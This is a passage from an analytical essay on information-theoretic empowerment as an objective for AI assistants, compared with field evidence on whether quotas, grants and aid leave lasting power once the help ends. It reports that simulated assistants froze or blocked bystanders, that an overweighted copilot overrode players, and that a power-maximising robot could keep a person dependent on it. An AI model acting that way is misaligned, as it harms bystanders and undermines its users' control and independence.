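The measure these researchers use comes from work on animals and artificial organisms. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single quantity that any creature would benefit from keeping high. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more options than they would otherwise. Counting possible actions is a poor measure of those options, because many actions have the same result and some have unpredictable ones.

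They borrowed a solution from the theory of communication. They treated an action as a message that someone sends, the world as the channel that carries it, and what the agent later perceives as the message that arrives. *Channel-capacity empowerment* is the largest possible mutual information between the actions and the resulting states:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

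A is the action and S is the resulting state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The difference is how much the action determines the result. "Max" means the calculation uses the mixture of actions that gives the largest difference.

Suppose a tenant gets into a lift with four working buttons, one for each floor. If she is equally likely to press any of them, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which floor she will reach. Once he knows which button she pressed, he has none. Her empowerment is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

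Now suppose the lift is faulty. It goes to the floor she chose 70 per cent of the time and to each of the other three floors 10 per cent of the time. The observer starts with the same 2 bits of uncertainty, but knowing the button no longer removes all of it:

H(S | A) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × (0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

Her empowerment is now about 0.64 bits, roughly a third of what it was, although she still has four buttons. If the lift were reliable but two buttons led to the same floor, her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the lift chose floors at random, she would have zero empowerment, however much she travelled.

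The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. After three presses of a working lift, the tenant is on one of four floors, so she still has 2 bits if only her final position counts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that counts the whole route. Three presses can produce 64 routes, which would give her 6 bits.

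*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that the measure concerns what someone could do, and the mixture of actions in the calculation needn't resemble what she actually does. A tenant who only ever goes home still has 2 bits. The measure is therefore useful to an assistant that doesn't know where she wants to go, but it ignores whether any of the floors are worth visiting. A lift to sixteen empty basements would score 4 bits, twice as much as a lift to her flat, a clinic, a school and a shop. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) similarly objects that the measure has no clear connection with people's ability to reach goals.

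### From robot laws to a moon landing

Polani later proposed that robots should maintain people's empowerment as well as their own. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect themselves. A robot can't follow the first law without knowing what counts as harm, which lawyers still dispute. But it can estimate empowerment without using language, from a model of what actions lead to. Injured people can usually do less, so a robot that kept someone's empowerment high would have a reason to protect her, and also a reason not to lock her in a room for her own safety.

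Salge and Polani illustrated this with proof-of-principle scenarios and did not claim it was a complete ethics for robots. They also cited an experiment by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. This suggests that the measure captures something people care about, at least while they are trying to control something.

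Du and colleagues then compared an empowering assistant with one that guessed goals. In their first experiment, a simple program stood in for the person and tried to reach a square on a grid. Only the assistant could move the blocks in its way. When the program started in the centre with blocks on all four sides, and the assistant had to choose between two possible goals, guessing always worked and took an average of 2.6 steps. When any square might be the goal, guessing worked only half the time. The guessing assistant sometimes put a block on the goal square. The program then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues and left them both stuck. The empowering assistant always succeeded but took an average of 4.8 steps.

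On this evidence, an assistant should guess the person's goal when it has a short, accurate list of possible goals. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest combining the two methods.

In their second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's commands and could change them, but it couldn't see the flags. Each participant practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Du and colleagues rewarded both copilots for successful landings and gave one an extra reward for empowerment. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with the empowering copilot, mainly because that one steadied and slowed the craft.

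Calculating true empowerment would have taken too long, so the copilot used a substitute. It simulated ten random futures and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if chance affects all situations about equally and only slightly. By this measure, a lift that chose floors at random would score as well as one that went to the floor selected.

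The players' ratings of their own control are less clear evidence than the landing figures. On a seven-point scale, players gave the empowering copilot 4.7 for leaving them enough control and the ordinary one 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so this kept the player's options open, but she couldn't use them while the copilot was overriding her.

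The experiment can't show whether players became better or worse pilots, because they practised before using either copilot and Du and colleagues report no solo flights afterwards. A copilot that handles the braking might let beginners master steering first, or it might leave them unable to brake. To find out, the researchers could have asked the players to fly alone at the end and compared them with people who had spent the same time practising alone, as others have done with ordinary AI tools.

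Du and colleagues recorded solo results for simulated pilots. A program that pressed the wrong button 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of rounds alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowering one. Its dependence on the empowering copilot was therefore about 19 percentage points. Because the program could neither learn nor forget, it would have gone back to 11.6 per cent without the copilot, and the gap came entirely from good help, as it did for the tenants who had a good lawyer.

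### Help that follows what people actually do

The substitute measure worked badly on harder problems. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a way to estimate empowerment from experience. They also changed the measure to *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person tends to take and what happens later. This leaves out the search for the mixture of actions that would maximize that information.

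If the tenant in the lift always presses the same button, an observer learns nothing from seeing her press it, so her effective empowerment at that moment is zero. Her channel-capacity empowerment is still 2 bits. The newer measure ignores options that nobody uses, which partly addresses the complaint about empty basements, but it could also give a low score to someone who has firmly made up her mind.

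Myers and colleagues tested their method on grids with up to ten obstacles and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. No people took part. In the kitchen, the "human" was a program that had learned to imitate human play. These are the average scores in the three kitchens:

| Kitchen | New method | Assistant that infers rewards | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
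| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every setting tested. In the cramped room, both older kinds of assistant did worse than one that moved at random, so an assistant that estimates empowerment badly can do worse than one with no plan. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from the simulated cooks.

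They also prove a theorem that connects empowerment with what people want. Under certain assumptions, and if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a person's average reward can't fall below a level that rises with her effective empowerment. One assumption is that her goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world, but real people's goals cover only a small, uneven selection of those states. The theorem is therefore somewhat reassuring about an assistant that serves many people with very different aims, but less so about one that serves a particular tenant.

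Some things people want reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that aimed only to maximize empowerment would have a reason to discourage them. It would also have a reason to give Pettit's drinker the key to his drinks cabinet as soon as he asked. People often exercise power by committing themselves, but a measure based only on the options still open counts every commitment as a loss.

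Myers and colleagues compare their assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make choices instead of prescribing the best life for her. But people judge parents largely by how their children manage after leaving home. A fair test of the comparison would take the assistant away from real people and see how they managed without it, but the kitchen experiments didn't involve any.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

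Programmers use AI assistants that offer to finish what they are typing. A common annoyance is that the assistant starts out helpful but then keeps going, making decisions the programmer didn't want it to make. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted effective empowerment to this problem in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. As far as they know, they were the first to train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, this way.

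The researchers reasoned that someone typing a predictable line of code has little influence over what comes next, because anybody would have typed much the same thing. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They made training examples by cutting off existing programs at random points. A language model then estimated how likely each possible continuation was, and they kept the longest stretch of the real program whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The threshold was about 80 per cent in one version and only about 6 per cent in the version they gave to people. The lower threshold can still select predictable code, since twenty words or symbols in a row that are each 87 per cent predictable have a joint probability of about 6 per cent.

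In simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the empowering assistant than with assistants trained on ordinary stretches of code.

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people and gave each of them one of two Python problems. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the empowering assistant, and the other was the same underlying model without the special training, which could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy the empowering assistant more in practice, a statistically significant preference. Sixty-one per cent also found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily have been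 chance.

People seem to have preferred the empowering assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, which works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, against 21. They therefore probably accepted less help from the assistant they preferred, and they also deleted less of what they accepted from it.

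This is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves the decisions to them, but not that they became more capable, because their only session alone came first. Ellis and colleagues could have added another session alone afterwards, but an hour on one problem is probably too short to change anyone's skill. Over several years, it might matter a great deal which parts of the work the assistant took over. An expert loses little by never typing routine code again, whereas a beginner may need to write it many times before she can recognise the real choices.

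Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that act on their own, doing for a person what she would predictably do herself. But predictable actions can still be important. The tenants' representative may vote for lift repairs at every meeting, so an assistant could cast her vote correctly without asking. She would save an evening, but the housing official would no longer have to face someone who might change her mind.

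### When helping one person weakens another

These experiments all involved one person and one assistant. Suppose a manager's assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms in case she needs them. She has more options, but her colleagues have fewer, and they never agreed to use the assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this *bystander disempowerment*. It is measured as the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acts at random minus the bystander's empowerment when the assistant tries to help the user.

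Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares, with boxes and walls in the way. The user and the bystander were programs that planned routes to their own goals, and each received a new goal after reaching the last. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to guess the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

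| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Guessing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the damage came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. Other assistants blocked the bystander's way or stayed on its goal. Assistants that guessed the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistants had less reason to freeze it because their calculations already assumed it would move at random.

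Figures around 50 per cent are weaker evidence than they look. Yang and colleagues count any loss of power, however small, so even an assistant whose training made no systematic difference to bystanders might disempower them in about half of the layouts. In the last row, a helpful assistant could also look harmless just because it froze the bystander less often than the random assistant it was compared with. Neither point explains the gap between 27 and 96 per cent, which is strong evidence that the assistant's objective makes a large difference. But the results don't show how much power the user or the bystander would have had alone, because the study made no comparison with having no assistant.

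One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two parties' empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both parties equal weight and admit that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Myers and colleagues had already warned that designers must choose carefully whose empowerment to maximise, since reversing one sign in their method would produce an assistant that minimised a political opponent's power. In the office, a joint objective would require someone to decide how to weigh the manager's convenience against that of colleagues who did not ask for her assistant.

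## Whether power given by people lasts after the givers leave

None of these experiments took the assistant away afterwards to test what its user could still do. Researchers have run this test many times on help given by people. They wait until a quota lapses or a charity leaves, then compare the people who had the help with similar people who never did.

The right way to test whether help causes dependence is to see how people do after the help ends. Suppose a city stops paying for a lawyer who helped a group of tenants win eight in ten repair disputes, while their neighbours, who never had a lawyer, go on winning two. If the tenants also drop to two, their extra power depended on the lawyer. If they win five, they have kept part of it. If they win one, the help has left them worse off than if they had never had it. The comparison with the neighbours is necessary because the city may have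 changed its repair rules in the meantime, which would have changed everyone's results.

### Reserved seats in Mumbai

Since the 1990s, Indian law has reserved at least a third of the seats on local councils for women. In Mumbai, a lottery chose the reserved wards for each election. Only women could stand in a reserved ward, but men could stand there again once the reservation moved elsewhere. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, compared wards that were reserved in 1997 but not in 2002 with wards that were open in both elections. Because the wards were chosen at random, the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

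The Siasat Daily's *Women win more than quotas*, a newspaper article on his results, reports that in 2002 women won 21.6 per cent of the previously reserved wards and 3.7 per cent of the others. This was partly because at least one woman stood in 73 per cent of the previously reserved wards, against 36 per cent of the others. But even where a woman did stand, women won about 30 per cent of the previously reserved wards (21.6 ÷ 73) and only about 10 per cent of the others (3.7 ÷ 36).

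Bhavnani tentatively suggests that the quota brought in women who could win an open election and showed parties that women could win. If so, a party that had nominated a woman only because the law required it might nominate her again to win the seat.

Women can therefore hold seats after the quota that gave them those seats ends, but men won back nearly four-fifths of these wards. The study covers only the first election after the quota, because ward boundaries were different at other times. Mumbai had fewer than 230 wards, so the result is based on a few dozen previously reserved ones, and a few close contests could have changed the ratio a lot.

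### Whether voters changed their minds

Voters who have seen a woman in office may think differently about the next woman who stands. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Powerful Women*, using data from West Bengal, where random assignment decided which village councils had to have a woman as chief. The sample covered 495 villages in 165 councils, according to *Perceptions of Female Leaders in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies.

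The researchers asked villagers to rate a hypothetical leader who was identical in every version except for being a man in some and a woman in others. In villages that had already had a woman chief, men rated the woman at least as highly as the man. This change took time, as villagers rated their first woman chief as less effective, but not their second. Women's opinions hardly changed, partly because women had been less prejudiced to begin with and partly because they were less likely to know about local politics.

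The effect on elections also came late. According to J-PAL, women made up 10.7 per cent of the members elected in May 2008 to councils where the law had required a woman chief for the previous two terms, or ten years, against 4.9 per cent elsewhere. J-PAL also reports that the share of women among chiefs rose from under 10 per cent to almost 18 per cent.

Men's beliefs about whether women could govern changed more in these villages than their feelings about being led by a woman, and they still disliked having women as leaders after two terms. A voter who thinks a woman would govern well but would still prefer a man may vote for her only when the man is clearly worse.

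### When a husband answers the phone

A much larger study has produced less encouraging results. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) repeated Bhavnani's comparison in the villages of Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, two northern states with about a fifth of India's population. It followed more than 25,000 village councils through four elections over some sixteen years. Each council has an elected head, the *sarpanch*, who oversees development work and identifies who should benefit from welfare schemes. The study compared how often women won this post in open elections in villages that had a quota at the previous election and in villages that did not.

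In Uttar Pradesh an earlier quota raised women's chances by 2, 1 and 4 percentage points in three successive pairs of elections, from a base of 15 to 19 per cent. In Rajasthan the changes were +1, −2 and 0 points, and only the fall was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect effects of about 2 to 4 points, so a gain like Mumbai's 18 points would have been obvious.

Repeated quotas in Uttar Pradesh did not have the cumulative effect they seemed to have in West Bengal. Villages with quotas at two earlier elections did no better than villages with one at the most recent election. Villages with three quotas did better, but that result did not hold when the researchers kept only the districts where quotas seemed to have been assigned properly at random.

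The fall in Rajasthan probably wasn't a backlash. After 2010 the state tended to assign quotas to villages that had not just had one, so the villages with open seats were no longer random. Sekhon and Titiunik (2012), in *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, warn that a lottery does not make every comparison based on it valid. In the eight districts where assignment still looked random, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood estimated a gain of 2 points instead of a loss, but there were too few villages for the estimate to mean much.

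To find out who was actually governing, researchers telephoned a random sample of Rajasthan's village heads in 2024, using the numbers the winners had given in sworn statements. Of the 377 calls answered in seats reserved for women, the elected woman answered 35 and a male relative answered 319. When callers asked a relative to put the woman on, almost none did. Some men introduced themselves as the *sarpanch pati*, the village head's husband, meaning that they really did the job. In open seats, where most heads are men, the elected head answered 305 of 400 calls.

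The researchers couldn't rule out that some of these women don't answer calls from strangers, but a gap between 9 and 76 per cent is hard to explain that way alone. Quotas didn't create the practice. Of the 32 women in open seats whose phones were answered, only five answered themselves. The researchers made no such calls in Uttar Pradesh, so their audit can't explain why quotas did slightly better there.

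A withdrawal test works only if people had some power to lose. A woman whose husband ran the council for her for five years held the formal authority but may have exercised very little of it. When the quota lapsed, she had no record to run on, and her neighbours had learned nothing about how a woman governs. The parents on the New Haven school council could also seldom use their authority, but nobody went to the meetings in their place.

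In Jaipur, Rajasthan's capital, women elected to quota seats answered about 32 per cent of calls themselves. This fits the idea that quotas have more lasting effects in cities because more of the women there govern for themselves. However, villages nearer a town or with higher female literacy gained no more from quotas than other villages. Party politics may explain part of the difference, since parties contest Mumbai's elections and can learn there that women can win, but they don't contest these village elections.

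### Quotas that lasted for decades

These quotas for women usually covered one or two terms, so one could argue that they ended too soon to have lasting effects. Quotas for India's Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable, have been in place since 1937. *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?* (Bhavnani 2016) uses an accident of arithmetic to study what happens when such quotas end.

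Each district is entitled to reserved seats in the state legislature in proportion to its Scheduled Caste population, and the number is usually a fraction. A district entitled to 2.4 seats may get two or three, depending on how its remainder compares with those of other districts. When commissions redrew the boundaries, some districts lost a reserved seat largely because of rounding. The 1974 change left 22 districts with fewer reserved seats, and the 2008 change left 34 with fewer. Bhavnani followed the first group until 2007 and the second until 2012.

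He detected no gain from past quotas in either the short or the long run, although he could probably have detected an increase of about 2 percentage points with his data. This was partly because Scheduled Caste politicians tended not to stand again once their seats were open to everyone. It isn't clear why, but they may have performed badly, or parties and voters may have discriminated against them. Quotas also stayed in force in other constituencies, so parties that wanted Scheduled Caste candidates could still place them there. If the government had abolished every reserved seat at once, parties might have behaved differently.

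A long reservation therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep Scheduled Caste candidates winning a seat after the reservation ends. But the result is also poor evidence that long reservation does harm. Some of the seats that opened in 2008 had been reserved since 1974, and Scheduled Caste candidates still did no detectably worse there than they would have without that history.

### A village project in Sierra Leone

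Some programmes try to change how a whole community makes decisions. After Sierra Leone's civil war, GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) gave villages money for local projects and sent outside facilitators. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel randomly chose which of 236 villages in two very different districts would have the project, as they describe in *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone* (2016). In the project villages, a facilitator visited regularly and helped people set up or reform a village development committee and open a bank account. The project required villages to include women and other people whom local leaders usually left out.

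According to the *GoBifo Project Evaluation Report*, the project's designers wanted new buildings, but they also hoped that long, intensive facilitation would make village institutions more democratic and leave people better able to act together. The researchers followed the villages for four years, until about the time the project finished in 2009.

The researchers asked people whether things had improved, but they also observed what villages did. They offered every village, including those without the project, vouchers that would pay part of the cost of building materials if the villagers raised the rest. They also gave each village a choice between two small gifts and watched how people decided. A village that had learned to organise should have raised more money, and more of its women and young people should have spoken up.

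The project villages had better public facilities and livelier local economies. Averaged over many measures, the gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, which would lift a village from the middle of the ranking to about the 62nd percentile. On collective action, decision-making and the involvement of people whom leaders usually left out, the average effect was about a tenth as large and could easily have been due to chance. The villagers had practised deciding together how to use the project's money, but they were no better at making decisions together when the researchers offered them something new.

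*Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) followed up on the project 11 years after its launch and roughly seven years after it ended. The gains in public goods and market activity were still large. Local institutions had also improved modestly, though less than Sierra Leonean policy-makers had predicted. The earlier study had found almost no such improvement, so the improvements may have grown slowly, or one of the results may be partly luck.

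Ellerman thought that people would neglect what they had built only to get aid, so he would probably have expected these buildings to fall into disrepair, but the villagers still had better facilities years later. The results on decision-making fit well with his view that rules people adopt for money leave their habits unchanged. GoBifo gave people a committee and rules for spending a grant, but chiefs kept their authority over land and disputes, so a young woman who had helped choose the site of a latrine still had good reason not to contradict the chief about anything else.

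### An asset or a cash grant

A household can keep a cow after the charity leaves, so whether a gift to poor people lasts depends less on anyone's continuing permission. In 2007 a programme in West Bengal called Targeting the Ultra Poor began giving very poor households an asset, usually livestock. It also gave them training, help with saving, and some money for food and other basic needs, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The support lasted about 18 months.

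Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, compared these households with others that a random draw had left out. The researchers surveyed both groups at the start and after 18 months, three years, seven years and ten years. At the last survey, more than eight years after the support ended, consumption was 0.6 standard deviations higher than in the comparison group, enough to move a household from the median to about the 73rd percentile. Income was 0.3 standard deviations higher, health 0.2 and food security 0.1. The effects grew for the first seven years and held until the tenth.

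One main reason the gains lasted was that the households, besides living off their cows, were better placed to take paid work, especially by migrating for it. If gifts generally taught people to wait for more gifts, these households would likely have looked for less work rather than better work. However, the trial provided training and livestock together, so it can't show whether the livestock alone would have been enough.

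In 2008 Uganda's government gave thousands of young people about 400 dollars each to start skilled trades such as tailoring or carpentry. They had applied in groups, and a lottery decided which eligible groups received the money. Four years later, recipients were working 17 per cent more and earning 38 per cent more than applicants who had lost the lottery. *The Long Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) reports that after nine years the differences in employment, earnings and consumption had disappeared.

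The recipients kept what the grant gave them, but the comparison group caught up. Recipients' investment levelled off, while the others raised their incomes through small businesses and casual work.

A difference in income between two groups can disappear because the recipients fall back or because the comparison group catches up. Suppose the comparison group earned 100 in year four and the recipients earned 138. If the recipients fell back to 100 while the comparison group stayed there, the gain was temporary and may have depended on the money. If everyone earned 150 by year nine, the difference would also be zero, but nobody would have lost income, and the recipients would have reached a higher income sooner. If the difference shrank steadily from 38 to zero over those five years, the recipients would have earned an extra 95 in total (38 × 5 ÷ 2), almost as much as the comparison group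 earned in year four.

For a 25-year-old, those extra earnings could pay for a house or keep a child in school. Blattman and colleagues describe the grants as more of a kick-start than a lift out of poverty. Recipients still owned more durable goods and were still more likely to work in a skilled trade, and their children may have been healthier. The grant had little effect on education or on how many children recipients had.

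The applicants who missed out in Uganda were probably not typical poor people. They had already found a group and planned a business, which may have made many of them likely to find another way to make money. The Bengali households were among the poorest in their villages. Economists have long suspected that some families are in a *poverty trap*, too poor to save for what would let them earn more. A gift could make a permanent difference to people in a trap but only a temporary one to people who were already getting out. That would explain both results, but the programmes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test this explanation.

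### Democracy that foreigners install

Mill predicted that a people would not keep liberty that foreigners had won for it. The evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on grants, because researchers can't assign invasions at random. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Monten and Downes used statistics to test whether countries became more democratic after a foreign power replaced their government. They studied seventy cases from the twentieth century and tried to allow for the fact that interveners don't choose their targets at random.

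Many interveners had no interest in democracy. In Guatemala in 1954, the United States helped to overthrow an elected president and put an army officer in his place. Researchers can learn little from such cases about whether foreigners can give people self-government, so Monten and Downes also considered whether the intervener had sponsored elections or made other democratic reforms. These reforms tended to work only where the country was already fairly rich, was not deeply divided by ethnicity or religion, and had some earlier experience of representative government.

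According to a policy brief for the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, poor and weak states are the easiest for a foreign power to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Afghanistan later fit this description. The government that grew out of the American invasion of 2001 collapsed in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. Foreign help had left its army dependent on American air support and foreign mechanics, and unable to fight without them.

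Intervention can leave a country worse off than it was before. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examines cases from the past two centuries and finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. Countries that attract invasions may be more prone to civil war anyway, and no statistical correction can fully rule this out.

This evidence supports Mill's prediction more than his explanation. He thought that people needed to want liberty enough to fight for it. Earlier experience of representative government could give people some of the habits he had in mind, but wealth and a lack of ethnic division have no obvious connection with courage. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies without a revolution, after foreign armies had defeated and occupied them. They are imperfect examples of what happens after the giver leaves, because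 American troops have stayed in both countries. But the United States doesn't choose their governments, and voters in both countries have voted out ruling parties, though in Japan only rarely.

### Why some gains lasted

People seem more likely to keep power that they have exercised themselves. The Bengali households ran their own small businesses, and some of the women who held reserved seats in Mumbai were later able to win open ones. A village head whose husband took her calls had much less experience to draw on. Exercising power can't be enough, however, because the villagers in Sierra Leone managed their own grants and still didn't run their affairs very differently afterwards.

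It also seems to matter whether anyone besides the benefactor has a reason to keep the arrangement going. Employers in the city paid Bengali migrants because they wanted the work done, and a party in Mumbai would renominate a woman if it thought she could hold the ward. But nobody in a Sierra Leonean village needed to ask a young woman's opinion once the project stopped requiring it. If the housing official expects a successor to abolish the tenants' seat, he might help the tenants become a group whose votes the city's politicians want, so that the politicians have a reason to defend the seat.

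These explanations were made after the results were known, from a handful of cases in different countries, and other explanations could probably fit the same results. The evidence on dependence is firmer. Apart from the doubtful fall in Rajasthan, none of the studies of quotas, grants and village projects found that people ended up worse off than similar people who had gone without. Help often had less lasting effect than its givers hoped, but that is different from making people less capable. Most of this help was short, though. Only the research on Scheduled Caste quotas followed people who had relied on the same benefactor for twenty or thirty years, which is what critics of welfare and aid usually worry about.

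The studies also measured different kinds of power. A person can gain income, public office or a voice in decisions without gaining the others. A woman in Rajasthan could hold office without having much say in how the council worked, and a village in Sierra Leone could get a new market without the chief listening to anyone new. In a 2015 article in *Science* on six similar programmes, including the one in West Bengal, Banerjee, Duflo and their co-authors found that families were still consuming more a year after the support ended, but that the programmes no longer had a detectable effect on women's say in household decisions.

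## Whether these AI objectives count power that depends on the AI

A poor household in West Bengal could keep its cow after the charity left, but most of the Mumbai wards reserved for women went back to men once the quota lapsed. People who design AI systems to increase human power have to decide whether the objective should distinguish lasting power from power that depends on continued support. Heitzig and Potham work out one such objective in detail in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. In its basic form, the objective fully counts power that someone has only while the AI cooperates. They suggest a way to correct this, but they have not tested it.

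### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham define power as the ability to reach a wide range of goals. Their robot doesn't know what a particular person wants and doesn't try to guess. It works from a list of things she might conceivably want, and for each one it estimates how likely she would be to get it if she tried. It also marks each estimate down a little for delay. Her individual power, in bits, is

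I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

C₁ is her chance of reaching the first goal on the list, C₂ is her chance of reaching the second, and so on. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Leaving delay aside, if she were certain to reach whichever of k goals she chose, every C would be 1, the sum would be k, and her power would be log₂ k bits.

The exponent gives reliable options more weight. Suppose one tenant can always get either the lift or the boiler repaired, while her neighbour has an even chance of getting whichever of four repairs he requests. Her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and his is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

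The chances also depend on how well the person can use her options, including how often she makes mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, someone picks from a menu and makes mistakes more often as the menu gets longer. The best length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If β and ζ are both 2, that is about six options. A robot that maximised channel-capacity empowerment would keep adding options. In another example, 10 per cent of her choices are mistakes, and the robot asks her to confirm a command once before obeying it.

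Heitzig and Potham's measure would therefore give the New Haven parents little credit for their authority over a budget they couldn't draft. A robot trying to raise their score would have a reason to explain the budget to them.

### Power that lasts only as long as the help

A person's chance of reaching a goal also depends on what the robot does. Heitzig and Potham set C at 1 if she has already reached the goal and at 0 if time has run out. Otherwise they work backwards from the future:

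C now = γ × average C one step later

The factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, gives less weight to goals reached later. The average covers everything that might happen next, given how she would pursue the goal and how other people and the robot would behave. Because the formula doesn't include who opens the kitchen door, the kitchen counts as equally reachable whether she has a key or the robot opens the door whenever she asks.

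Calculating power this way makes sense because a robot that got no credit for its own help would have no reason to open a heavy door for someone who could never open it alone. But under this formula, the robot gets the same credit for opening a door that the person could have learned to open herself.

Returning to channel-capacity empowerment would not solve this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a later paper by Heitzig and two other colleagues, treats the robot's behaviour as part of the channel, so a door that the robot opens on request transmits a person's choice just as well as one she unlocks herself. In one example, a robot can let a person control either a board of seven switches or the routes to four goals, but not both. Over three steps, the switches give a channel capacity of 9 bits and the routes about 3.7,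 so a robot maximising channel capacity would choose the switches, even though none of them helps her reach a goal. Heitzig and Potham's measure would favour the routes. Under either measure, though, she has power only because of how the robot chooses to behave.

The same paper suggests a way to monitor the power that users of a real system retain. An operator would use the system's logs to measure how often people got what they were pursuing and how many goals a typical outcome satisfied, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Together these figures give a minimum, in bits, for how much the outcomes reflect people's goals. This could reveal that a system had started to ignore its users, but not that they depended on the system, because the logs record only what happened while it was running. If a robot always opened whichever of four rooms a person asked for, the logs would show the maximum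 of 2 bits every day until the robot broke down.

### Three keys or a doorkeeper

An invented example shows how much the chance of a breakdown matters. Suppose a woman lives in a building with four rooms, and a robot can either stand by and open any room on request, or give her keys to three of the rooms and go off to do other work. If it stands by, she can reach four rooms, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it gives her the keys, she can reach three, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

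If the robot stands by and then disappears, she can use only the room she is in, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she has the keys, she keeps her 1.58 bits whatever happens to the robot.

If the robot has no chance of failing, her power scores higher when it stands by. A robot that maximised her power would therefore keep her dependent on it, even if it had no aim of controlling her.

Now suppose the robot fails with probability q. If designers averaged the bits, standing by would be worth 2 × (1 − q) bits. The keys, worth 1.58 bits, would score higher when q exceeded about 0.21.

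Heitzig and Potham's formula makes the robot more cautious than an average would. It has three further exponents, which set how strongly the robot avoids inequality between people, unevenness over time, and uncertainty. With all three set to 1, the robot takes 1 divided by the number of goals within reach (strictly, the sum inside the logarithm) for each person at each future moment. It adds these fractions, giving later moments less weight, and tries to keep the expected total low. Someone who can reach four rooms contributes 1/4, and someone who can reach only one contributes 1.

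In the example, take one person and one future step, and ignore discounting. If the robot stands by, the expected total is 1/4 when it works and 1 when it fails. If it hands over the keys, the total is always 1/3. The keys score better when

(1 − q) × 1/4 + q × 1 > 1/3, which means q > 1/9

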